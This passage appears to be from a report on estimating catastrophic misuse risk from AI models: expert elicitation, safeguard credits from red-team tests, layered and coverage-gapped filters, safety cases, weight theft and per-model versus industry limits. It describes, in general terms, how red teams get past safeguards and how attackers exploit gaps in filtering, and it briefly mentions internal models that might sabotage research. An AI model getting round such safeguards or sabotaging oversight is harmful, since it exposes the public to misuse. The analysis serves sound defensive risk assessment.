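Whether a study recruits specialists or superforecasters can affect its estimate more than which individuals agree to take part. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

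Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on the risk of a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, so their gap on AI was not a general difference in temperament. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives a median of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biorisk experts. Both groups could start from past pandemics, but on AI they had to rely on their own sense of where the technology was heading.

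There are arguments for preferring either group on AI. Experts know the technology, which may have mattered more in this tournament because it closed in October 2022, just before ChatGPT made recent progress widely known. But people who work on a danger may have chosen to because they already thought it serious. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on political and economic questions whose answers became known within months or a few years.

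Later results do not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

If a similar gap applied to attempts per year in the running example, replacing a panel of experts who estimated 2 with a panel of superforecasters would reduce the estimate to about 0.25 and the risk to 0.025%. Readers can see this difference if the analyst reports the two groups separately. If the analyst pools them, the result depends on how many of each the analyst happened to invite.

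Question wording can have an even larger effect on people with no experience of small probabilities. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. One format asked for percentages and the other for odds, and they showed different example probabilities. Experts are probably less suggestible. But the tournament's background material on AI listed earlier estimates, several of them 5%, and some readers of the results suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure.

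### Mean, median and geometric mean

A pooling rule turns the experts' answers into one. The five answers in the running example give different results under four common rules:

| Pooling rule | Attempts per year | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.20% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 1.13 | 0.113% | No |
| Geometric mean | 1.03 | 0.103% | No |
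| Median | 0.9 | 0.09% | Yes |

If each expert is equally likely to be correct, the mean is the right figure to compare with the limit, for the same reason as with the risk estimates in the previous section. But one expert can dominate the mean. The expert who said 6.4 accounts for 64% of the total. That expert might have misread the question, perhaps by counting every online threat as an attempt.

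The median protects against such mistakes. It would still be 0.9 if the highest answer were 640. But a high answer would have just as little effect if the expert gave it because of something the other four did not know. Medians also cause a problem when analysts add them up across scenarios. Suppose three experts each expect one attempt a year, but each in a different scenario and none in the other two. The median for every scenario is zero, so the total is zero, although all three experts expect an attempt.

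To calculate the geometric mean of five answers, an analyst multiplies them and takes the fifth root. This treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as errors of the same size, which is reasonable when experts disagree by orders of magnitude. When the answers are probabilities, analysts often take the geometric mean of the odds. If all the experts then learn the same new fact and update correctly, the result is the same whether the analyst pools their answers before or after the update, which is not true of the ordinary mean. The weakness of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. If the lowest expert in the example had said 0.02 instead of 0.2, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.65 and the developer would have passed, while the ordinary mean would have barely changed.

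An analyst who thinks the highest answer is a mistake can keep the mean and question the answer in the discussion, where the expert can correct or defend it. If the expert defends it, the analyst needs a better reason than the size of the answer to switch to the median. A reviewer who has the individual answers can recalculate the estimate under every rule for combining them in a few minutes, and should ask whether the analyst chose the rule before seeing the answers.

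### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

All these rules treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions from their field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle value and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer. With 20 questions, about 18 of an expert's ranges should contain the true answer.

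Cooke's method scores experts on how well their stated probabilities match the results (their statistical accuracy) and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight, so one or two people may determine the combined estimate. In the running example, the estimated risk would be 0.07% if the experts who said 0.5 and 0.9 shared all the weight equally, and 0.42% if the experts who said 2 and 6.4 did.

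The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that supporters of performance weighting had tested it on the same questions they used to set the weights, which makes it look better than it is. When he held some questions back, it did not consistently beat equal weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with 33 newer studies. They also tested on held-back questions, and found that performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the studies. The performance-weighted answers were more precise than the equally weighted ones but had lower statistical accuracy. This is a drawback when setting a risk limit, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the high values that matter most.

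Suitable test questions are also hard to find. Cybersecurity has decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that there is nothing comparable for sophisticated biological attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from domain experts, and lists elicitation methods among the field's open questions.

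The laboratory trial gives some idea of how weighting might change an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute picked the 15 forecasters who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. Their median for outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the trial's results. The 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, so this weighting would have excluded every virologist from a judgement about viruses. The institute acknowledges that choosing the top fifth was arbitrary. Predicting how well beginners will do in a laboratory is also only part of predicting an epidemic.

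The existential risk tournament included long-run questions that could not be scored against outcomes until as late as 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Some evidence suggests that people who score well this way are also more accurate on short-range questions. But the method cannot reward an expert for being right when everyone else is wrong, and such an expert might well be the one to warn of an unprecedented catastrophe.

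## Crediting safeguards

The experts' pooled answers estimate the risk from a model without safeguards. Analysts then apply a safeguard credit, which lowers this estimate to account for measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning users who keep making such requests.

With a credit of 95% instead of 80%, the developer in the running example would pass easily:

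| Safeguard credit | Share of risk left | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0% | No |
| 80% | 20% | 0.20% | No |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10% | No |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05% | Yes |

Raising a safeguard's assumed effectiveness from 80% to 95% divides the remaining risk by four, though the improvement sounds modest. Reviewers may therefore find it easier to think about the share of risk left, because the estimate is proportional to that share.

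A credit can be based on expert judgement alone, as in the biosecurity forecast in the previous section, which implied a credit of about 89%. But developers can also test their safeguards. To justify a credit, a developer needs evidence that its safeguards stop determined users, cover every way of accessing the model and keep working over time. It also needs evidence that it can respond quickly when they fail.

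Developers can present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, which rests on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability, from a control case, which relies on safeguards. Credit for safeguards belongs in a control case, because a model that cannot help an attacker adds no risk for safeguards to remove.

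### From red-team tests to a yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could turn test results into a risk estimate. The example covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

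The tests rely on a red team, a group of people the developer pays to try to get past its safeguards.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat experts write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need | A test set |
| 2 | The red team tries to get useful answers, which the developer grades from 0 to 1 against the unprotected model's | A curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent |
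| 3 | The developer adds the time that account bans would cost, which it measures separately | Adjusted curves |
| 4 | Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, how long novices would persist and how likely they are to succeed, with and without the unprotected model | Risk without the model, and risk with it unprotected |
| 5 | The developer adds the time lost to safeguards to each attempt | Risk with the protected model |
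| 6 | The developer subtracts the risk without the model | Marginal risk per year |

Step 5 connects the tests to the risk. Suppose an attacker can use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model, so that *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those answers takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

**chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days, without them**

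The attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, and some people give up before they finish. Averaging the chance of success over how long people persist, then multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage per success, gives the yearly risk. (The printed equation for the risk without the model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would make a protected model look safer than no model at all.)

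The safeguard credit follows from these figures:

**credit = 1 − marginal risk with safeguards / marginal risk without safeguards**

For example, suppose an attack takes 60 days with an unprotected model, and 30% of those who start would keep going that long. If safeguards add 90 days and 6% would keep going for 150 days, successes fall by 80%, ignoring anyone who would have succeeded without AI. If instead 12% would keep going for 150 days, the credit falls to 60% and the estimate in the running example doubles to 0.40%, even though the red team's results are the same.

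The credit therefore depends as much on guesses about attackers' patience as on the tests. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative. The calculation assumes, for example, that attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected model, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They also warn that a model with too many cautious assumptions could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

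### Testing against determined users

The credit a filter deserves can differ from the share of harmful requests it blocks, because it also depends on how many answers an attack needs and how many times the attacker can try. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, someone who needs a single answer and makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting it. If an attack needs ten separate answers and the attacker has only one try at each, even a filter that blocks 80% of requests would stop nearly every attack. Clymer and colleagues measure the time an attacker needs, which accounts for both repeated attempts and the number of answers required. They say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few answers.

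The red team also has to be at least as capable as the attackers it represents. In the example safety case, its members are more skilled than novices, have at least as many resources, and earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards. They own no shares in the developer, because shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

Different testers can find very different numbers of weaknesses in the same safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Credit for the safeguards based only on those other channels might have been too high. If several teams have tested the safeguards, a reviewer should ask for the results of the most successful one.

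High credits also require a lot of testing. If none of 29 independent, representative attacks succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 attacks without a success, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Attacks by the same few testers are unlikely to be independent, so more attacks would be needed in practice.

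Results for novices do not apply to better-resourced attackers. Suppose that in the running example, safeguards remove 95% of the risk from lone actors but only 50% of the risk from organised groups:

| Attackers | Marginal risk before safeguards | Credit | Marginal risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6% | 95% | 0.03% |
| Organised groups | 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% | 50% | 0.20% |
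| Total | 1.0% | 77% | 0.23% |

An analyst who applied the 95% credit to both would report 0.05%, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

Records of blocked misuse are weaker evidence than tests. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). This shows that some people attempt such misuse and that the safeguards block some of their attempts. To decide how much credit to give the safeguards, an analyst would also need to know how many attempts they missed.

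### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The product rule for conditional steps applies here too, so the second layer should be judged by how well it catches attacks that have already passed the first.

Suppose each of two safeguards stops 80% of attacks when tested alone. If they fail independently, 20% × 20% = 4% of attacks get through. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 20% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

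| Arrangement | Share left | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 0.20% | No |
| Two layers, independent failures | 4% | 0.04% | Yes |
| Two layers, the second stops half of what the first misses | 10% | 0.10% | No |
| Two layers, identical failures | 20% | 0.20% | No |

The developer passes only if the second layer stops more than half of the attacks that get past the first. Testing each layer separately cannot show this, so the developer has to test the second layer on attacks that got past the first, or test the whole system at once, as Clymer and colleagues mostly do.

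Layers that have something in common are likely to fail together. Two filters trained on the same examples may overlook the same unusual request, and one configuration error may switch both off. Developers can reduce the overlap by designing the second layer to catch what the first tends to miss. If the two never failed on the same attack, no attack would get past both, so independent failure is not the best possible case.

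An extra stage can also make protection worse. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI in two stages. The first flags suspicious activity and the second removes false alarms, so a person looks only if both stages raise the alarm. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the correct alarms. If two independent stages each recognise 80% of attacks and both must raise the alarm, together they report only 64%. An analyst who treated them as backups, as if either alarm were enough, would credit them with 96%.

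Murray and colleagues warn that if evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, every risk estimate that uses the test results will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once analysts include it explicitly.

### Gaps in coverage

Even a very effective safeguard can't stop attacks in traffic it doesn't check. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attacks in the traffic it checks, but checks only 90% of all traffic. If attacks are spread evenly across all traffic, the share that gets through is 90% × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

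The share is higher if attackers seek out the gap:

| Share of attacks through the gap | Share of risk left | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05% | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.145% | No |
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.335% | No |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% | No |

With a 95% filter, the developer reaches the limit when about 5.3% of attacks go through the gap. If 10% do, improving the filter would hardly help, because even a perfect filter on the rest of the traffic would leave a risk of 0.10%.

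Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed such a gap. According to The Next Web, which quoted the report, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges over those eleven months.

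Through a single error, a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. These were separate layers, since logs let reviewers find what a filter has missed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. In its February report, Anthropic had listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters among its protections. The contractors were in effect exempt too, but they had not gone through that vetting.

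Once Anthropic had found the gap, it used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search everything the contractors had written:

| Group of transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-team exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the red-team exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

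This is good evidence that nothing obvious went wrong, but its strength depends on how many harmful conversations the model failed to flag. The sample of 30 was also small enough to have missed a problem affecting nearly a tenth of the 378 red-team transcripts.

The review also says little about how much credit Anthropic should have claimed while the gap was open. A gap in a safeguard raises risk even if no harm results. The February report did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its February rating for known types of chemical or biological weapon from "very low" to "low".

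Neither rating includes a number, and the count of 133 million exchanges is not enough to work out the size of the correction, because the effect on risk depends on the share of dangerous attempts that might have gone through the platforms. Anthropic said the discovery made it think other similar problems were more likely. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the main worry, and pointed to another lapse that went unnoticed for some time, in which models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

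A reviewer can look for gaps by asking for a list of every route to the model, including internal tools, contractors, business partners and older versions, and checking which safeguards run on each. Protections may also differ between models. In February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had real-time filters, while the less capable Sonnet 4 had more basic protections. Giving the whole company a single credit for its safeguards would have hidden this difference.

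### Durability and speed of response

Safeguards that work on release day may not work for the whole year. After release, many more people look for weaknesses, and anyone who finds one can share it. Anthropic has written that the effectiveness of its safeguards "may shift dynamically" and that it will keep monitoring them.

If a safeguard credited with removing 95% of the risk fails completely for a month, the average share of risk remaining over the year rises from 5% to about 13%, and the estimate in the running example rises to 0.13%. The developer would reach the 0.1% limit after about 19 days without protection. This assumes that risk rises as soon as the safeguard fails and falls as soon as it works again.

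Harm may not follow immediately when safeguards fail, because an attack takes time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a method for defeating all the safeguards suddenly became available. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying a problem, which is soon enough in this example. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary and would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

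The simulation also assumes that news of the weakness does not attract more attackers. The month begins only when the developer identifies the problem. Anthropic's filter gap lasted eleven months, and if a failure as complete as the simulated one went unnoticed for that long, risk would exceed the threshold well before the month began.

In another incident at Anthropic, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach without the biological filters for about two weeks. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained that model within 90 minutes of learning of the problem, according to The Next Web. A credit should reflect the whole period of exposure, including the time before the developer learned of it, so a reviewer should ask how long past failures went undetected as well as how quickly the developer fixed them.

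### Confidence in the argument

Any claim about safeguards could be wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case as a whole. They used an inability case about cyberattacks, but the part they worked through is a claim about speed of response, namely that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

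This claim depends on three smaller claims supported by evidence and four assumptions that connect the evidence and claims. The researchers combined the probabilities of these seven components in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower bound even if the components are related.

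With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three smaller claims, and further doubts about the assumptions, the product method gave about 20% confidence. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven components had to be about 99.3% certain if all were equally likely to hold. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more components.

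Confidence in the argument is separate from the credit the argument supports, but both affect the estimate. Suppose the developer in the running example has an argument for a 95% credit, and that its safeguards would provide no protection if the argument were wrong:

| Confidence in each of seven components | Confidence in the argument | Expected credit | Marginal risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
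| 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 90% | 0.096% |
| 98% | 87% | 82% | 0.175% |

If the analyst is only 98% sure of each component, the estimate more than triples and the developer fails. Assuming no protection is pessimistic, because safeguards often turn out to be weaker than expected but not useless. However, an analyst who enters 95% as though the argument were certain leaves out the risk that it is wrong.

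Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting the same claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one fails. They also recommend asking outsiders to look for flaws. Some doubts are still hard to remove. In their example, the developer has to monitor for attacks nobody has seen before and cannot be sure its monitoring would recognise one.

### Stolen weights and open models

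Filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the model, but the developer cannot keep it in place once someone else controls the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic has separate standards for deployment safeguards and security, and an estimate needs evidence about both.

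Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards stay in place, on the grounds that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. This is plausible for a novice using a hosted service. But a foreign intelligence agency might be able to steal the weights, and a novice could use them if anyone leaked them. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for still treating nation-state attackers as out of scope in its security for model weights.

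The effect of theft grows over time, because a developer cannot take back a stolen copy. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights reaches about 10% by the end of the fifth year. If every attacker could then use the copy, the running example's estimate with a 95% credit would rise from 0.05% to about 0.14%. A thief who kept the copy secret would add much less misuse risk, so the analyst also has to estimate who would get access.

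Comparable open-weight models limit what a developer's safeguards can achieve even if nobody steals anything. The original calculation in the running example assumes that a blocked attacker has no other AI to use. Suppose instead that an open model gives each attempt a 0.4% chance of success, like the existing models in the section on baselines. If safeguards block 95% of attempts and those attackers switch to the open model, the total risk is

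**2 × (5% × 0.6% + 95% × 0.4%) = 0.82% per year**

Subtracting the 0.2% baseline leaves a marginal risk of 0.62% with the safeguards and 1.0% without them. The safeguards block 95% of attempts but remove only 38% of the risk that AI adds, and perfect safeguards would remove only 40%.

The developer's own contribution is only 0.02% when measured against a baseline that includes the open model. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who measures the risk against a world without AI cannot also claim the full 95% credit, because that would treat blocked attackers as if they had no AI. A reviewer can catch this error by asking what the analyst assumed blocked attackers would do next.

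## Counting risk per model, per company or across the industry

The 0.2% in the running example is the yearly marginal risk from all the developer's models together, after safeguards. Suppose the developer has four models in service and attackers use them equally, making an average of half an attempt a year with each. Each model's risk is then 0.5 × 0.5% × 20% = 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit. The developer meets the limit if it applies to each model but exceeds it if it applies to the whole company.

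The unit of account is what a limit applies to, and over what time. The same four models give very different results under different units:

| Unit of account | Estimate | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One release, over three months in service | 0.0125% | Yes |
| One model, per year | 0.05% | Yes |
| One model, over three years in service | 0.15% | No |
| All the company's models, per year | 0.20% | No |
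| Five such companies, per year | 1.0% | No |
| All the company's models, over ten years | 2.0% | No |

The row for five companies assumes two attempts a year for each company's models, or ten in total. The highest figure in the table is about 160 times the lowest.

Financial firms face the same issue. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio will probably not exceed. A value-at-risk of $1 million means little unless the firm also states the portfolio, the period and the level of confidence.

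A risk limit should be stricter if it covers less. Koessler and colleagues say this of both the number of scenarios and the length of time. They suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the period.

### Accumulation over models and years

The formula for several independent attempts also applies to several models. If each of *n* independent models has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe in a year, then

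**chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

If 20 models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and these risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over ten years, or 200 model-years, the chance rises to about 18%, even though each model's yearly risk stays at 0.1%. To keep the total for 20 models below 0.1% a year, each would have to stay below about 0.005%.

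Twenty may be a low number. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mention estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. With 200 models at 0.1% each, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 18% in one year. The drafters had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and wanted the Commission to narrow them to the most advanced models. Narrowing the rules would focus attention on the models that probably carry the most risk individually, but the models left out would still add to the total.

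The formula can overstate the chance of a catastrophe if the models' risks depend on the same unknown factor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 20 models have a yearly risk of 1%, and a 90% chance that all are harmless. Each model's average risk is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.8% in the first year, close to the earlier result, but only 8.7% over ten years instead of 18%. The expected number of catastrophes over the decade is 0.2 in both cases, but they are more likely to occur together when the models share a weakness.

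Analysts also have to avoid counting the same attackers several times. In the running example, an analyst who assigned both yearly attempts to each of the four models would give each model a score of 0.2% and the company a total of 0.8%, which is four times the correct figure. A reviewer can check that the attempts assigned to the models add up to the number assumed for the company.

### The case for each unit

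A limit on each model gives the developer a clear duty and applies to a decision it already has to make, whether to release the model. Developers also run most of their tests on individual models. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which regulators would compare risk estimates with a set tolerance before certifying a system for deployment.

*Responsible Scaling*, an older proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also applies yearly thresholds to single models. One of its options would place a model in a category requiring stricter protection if its risk before safeguards exceeded 0.01% a year. Each model in the running example has a risk of 0.25% before safeguards, 25 times that threshold. Comparing the 0.01% threshold directly with the running example's 0.1% limit would be misleading, because the two differ in the unit they apply to and in how they treat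 safeguards.

A company-wide limit covers the whole product line and can include models that only employees use. It also lets the developer use most of the allowed risk on one risky but valuable model. US rules for rocket launches allow a similar trade-off between hazards. According to Koessler and colleagues, the rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total allowed risk barely changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rules and passed under the new one.

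Company boundaries can change without changing the danger. Two developers with risks of 0.08% each would both be within the limit, but if they merged, the new company would have a risk of 0.16% and exceed it. A developer over the limit could get under it by moving some of its models into a separate company. A rule would therefore need to define ownership.

The public bears the risk from the whole industry, so an industry-wide limit is closest to what a society would want to control, but no company can meet it alone. If five companies share a 0.1% limit equally, each gets 0.02%, and when a sixth enters the industry, the others have to reduce their risk. An equal division would also give a company with one small model the same allowance as a company with hundreds of millions of users.

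Anthropic cites this dependence on others to explain a change in its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This could happen, but every developer could use the same reasoning. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies took their competitors' expected risk into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

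A regulator could combine these limits by setting an industry total, giving each company a share and requiring an estimate for each model before release. Each estimate would then show how much of the company's share the model would use.

### Diluting a per-model figure

A developer can lower each model's score without lowering its own total risk by spreading that risk across more models. If the developer in the running example had only one model, that model would score 0.2%. Two models would score 0.10% each, exactly at the limit, and three would score 0.067% each, below the limit. The developer's total risk would be 0.2% in every case. Developers often have good commercial reasons to offer several models, such as providing a cheaper one for simple tasks, so a long product line is not evidence that a developer is trying to evade a limit.

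Short service lives have the same effect if the limit applies to each release over its lifetime. Suppose the developer runs one model at a time and replaces it every three months. Each release then carries a quarter of the yearly risk, or 0.05%. With monthly releases, each would carry 0.017%. All these figures measure risk against a baseline of no AI, so the dilution does not depend on comparing each release with its predecessor.

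If a limit is expressed as a rate, retiring a model early does not make it look safer. The nuclear industry uses reactor-years and aviation uses flight hours for this reason. A risk of 0.05% over three months is a rate of 0.2% a year. But a rate does not prevent a company from dividing the risk among several models in service at once. Four models running together all year could each have a rate of 0.05% a year, and the company's yearly total would be the same as if it had run four models in succession, each with a 0.05% risk over three months.

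Slow attacks are harder to count. If a group takes two years to build a weapon while the developer replaces its model every three months, the group might use eight releases. An analyst who counts only attacks that begin and end while a single release is in service would not count this attack for any of them. A reviewer should ask for a dated list of every model in service during the year, including internal ones, and ask how the analyst handled attacks that spanned several models.

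### Dividing the risk when attackers use several models

Attackers can also use several models at once, so a limit on each model or company needs a rule for dividing the risk. Suppose three companies each have one model. Models A and B are equally good at planning an attack, and C is the only model that gives useful laboratory advice. AI adds 0.2% to the yearly risk if C and at least one of A and B are available, and nothing otherwise.

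The but-for test from law assigns responsibility to a model if the harm would not have occurred without it. Koessler and colleagues treat this as the minimum condition for counting a harm towards a limit, though they suggest narrowing the rule further, for example to direct effects. Under the test, model A is responsible for nothing because the attackers could use model B instead, and the same applies to B. Model C is responsible for all of the added risk because there would be none without it.

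Dividing the risk equally would give each model a third of it. This rule is easy to apply but doesn't account for how much each model helped. If attackers also used two other models for trivial tasks, C's share would fall from 0.067% to 0.04%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes each model's contribution into account. The analyst imagines the models arriving one at a time and records how much risk each adds when it arrives. A model's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

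| Order of arrival | Model that adds the 0.2% |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C adds the risk in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The three rules therefore divide the risk as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 0% | 0% | 0.20% |
| Equal shares | 0.067% | 0.067% | 0.067% |
| Shapley value | 0.033% | 0.033% | 0.133% |

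With a 0.1% limit on each model, all three would pass under equal shares, but C would fail under the other two rules.

Shapley values always add up to the total risk. The but-for figures also do so here, at 0.2%, but often they do not. If another company released a model as good as C at laboratory advice, no single model would be necessary, so every but-for figure would be zero, although the risk would still be 0.2%. If A and C were the only models, each would be necessary, and their but-for figures would add up to 0.4%.

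However, Shapley values require a risk estimate for every combination of models. Three models have eight combinations, counting the one with no models, and 20 models have more than a million. The analyst would also need information that competitors may not share about their models. Splitting can still distort the result. If A's owner released a second, identical planning model, the value of each planning model would fall to 0.017% and C's would rise to 0.15%, although C had not changed. An industry-wide limit doesn't require dividing the risk among models, because the total is 0.2% under any rule.

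### What the EU code and Anthropic's reports cover

The EU's code of practice counts risk per model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the voluntary code assess the systemic risks "stemming from the model" and decide whether these are acceptable. They must do a full assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout its lifecycle, at points they define by measures such as elapsed time, training compute or user access.

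The EU's definition of a model limits how finely a developer can split its product line. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer builds from the same large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, including versions fine-tuned for a special purpose. The four models in the running example would count as a single model with a risk of 0.2% if they all came from one such run, or as four models with a risk of 0.05% each if they came from separate runs. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original's compute, and its duties cover only the modification.

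According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the code also lets a company skip independent external evaluation if it can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. This can be a sensible way to reduce testing, but it doesn't justify counting two similar models as one when adding up their risks. Similar models are also more likely to share an undiscovered weakness.

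Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a company-wide account. Anthropic describes the February report as an assessment of "Anthropic's activities as a whole", but it concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and deals with other models more briefly. That works if the strongest model accounts for most of the risk, but a weaker model with more users or fewer safeguards could add more to the total. The report's chapter on known types of chemical and biological weapon partly allows for this by also examining the less protected Sonnet 4.

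The current Anthropic policy sets these coverage rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Public models | All those deployed on the coverage date |
| Internal models | Those with misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above those of models in an earlier report |
| Coverage date | No more than 30 days before publication |
| Frequency | Every three to six months |
| Between reports | A separate analysis of a new public model that is significantly more capable, or of an internal model that is significantly riskier, than any the company has publicly analysed |

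Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but employees were using it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks, Axios reported. Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A limit on released models would not have applied to Model 2, although an internal model could sabotage research or help to train a misaligned successor. Anthropic did include Model 2 in its August report. Under the EU code, companies should take account of models they are developing or using when they write their safety frameworks, but a model that stays internal may never trigger the full assessment required before a market launch.

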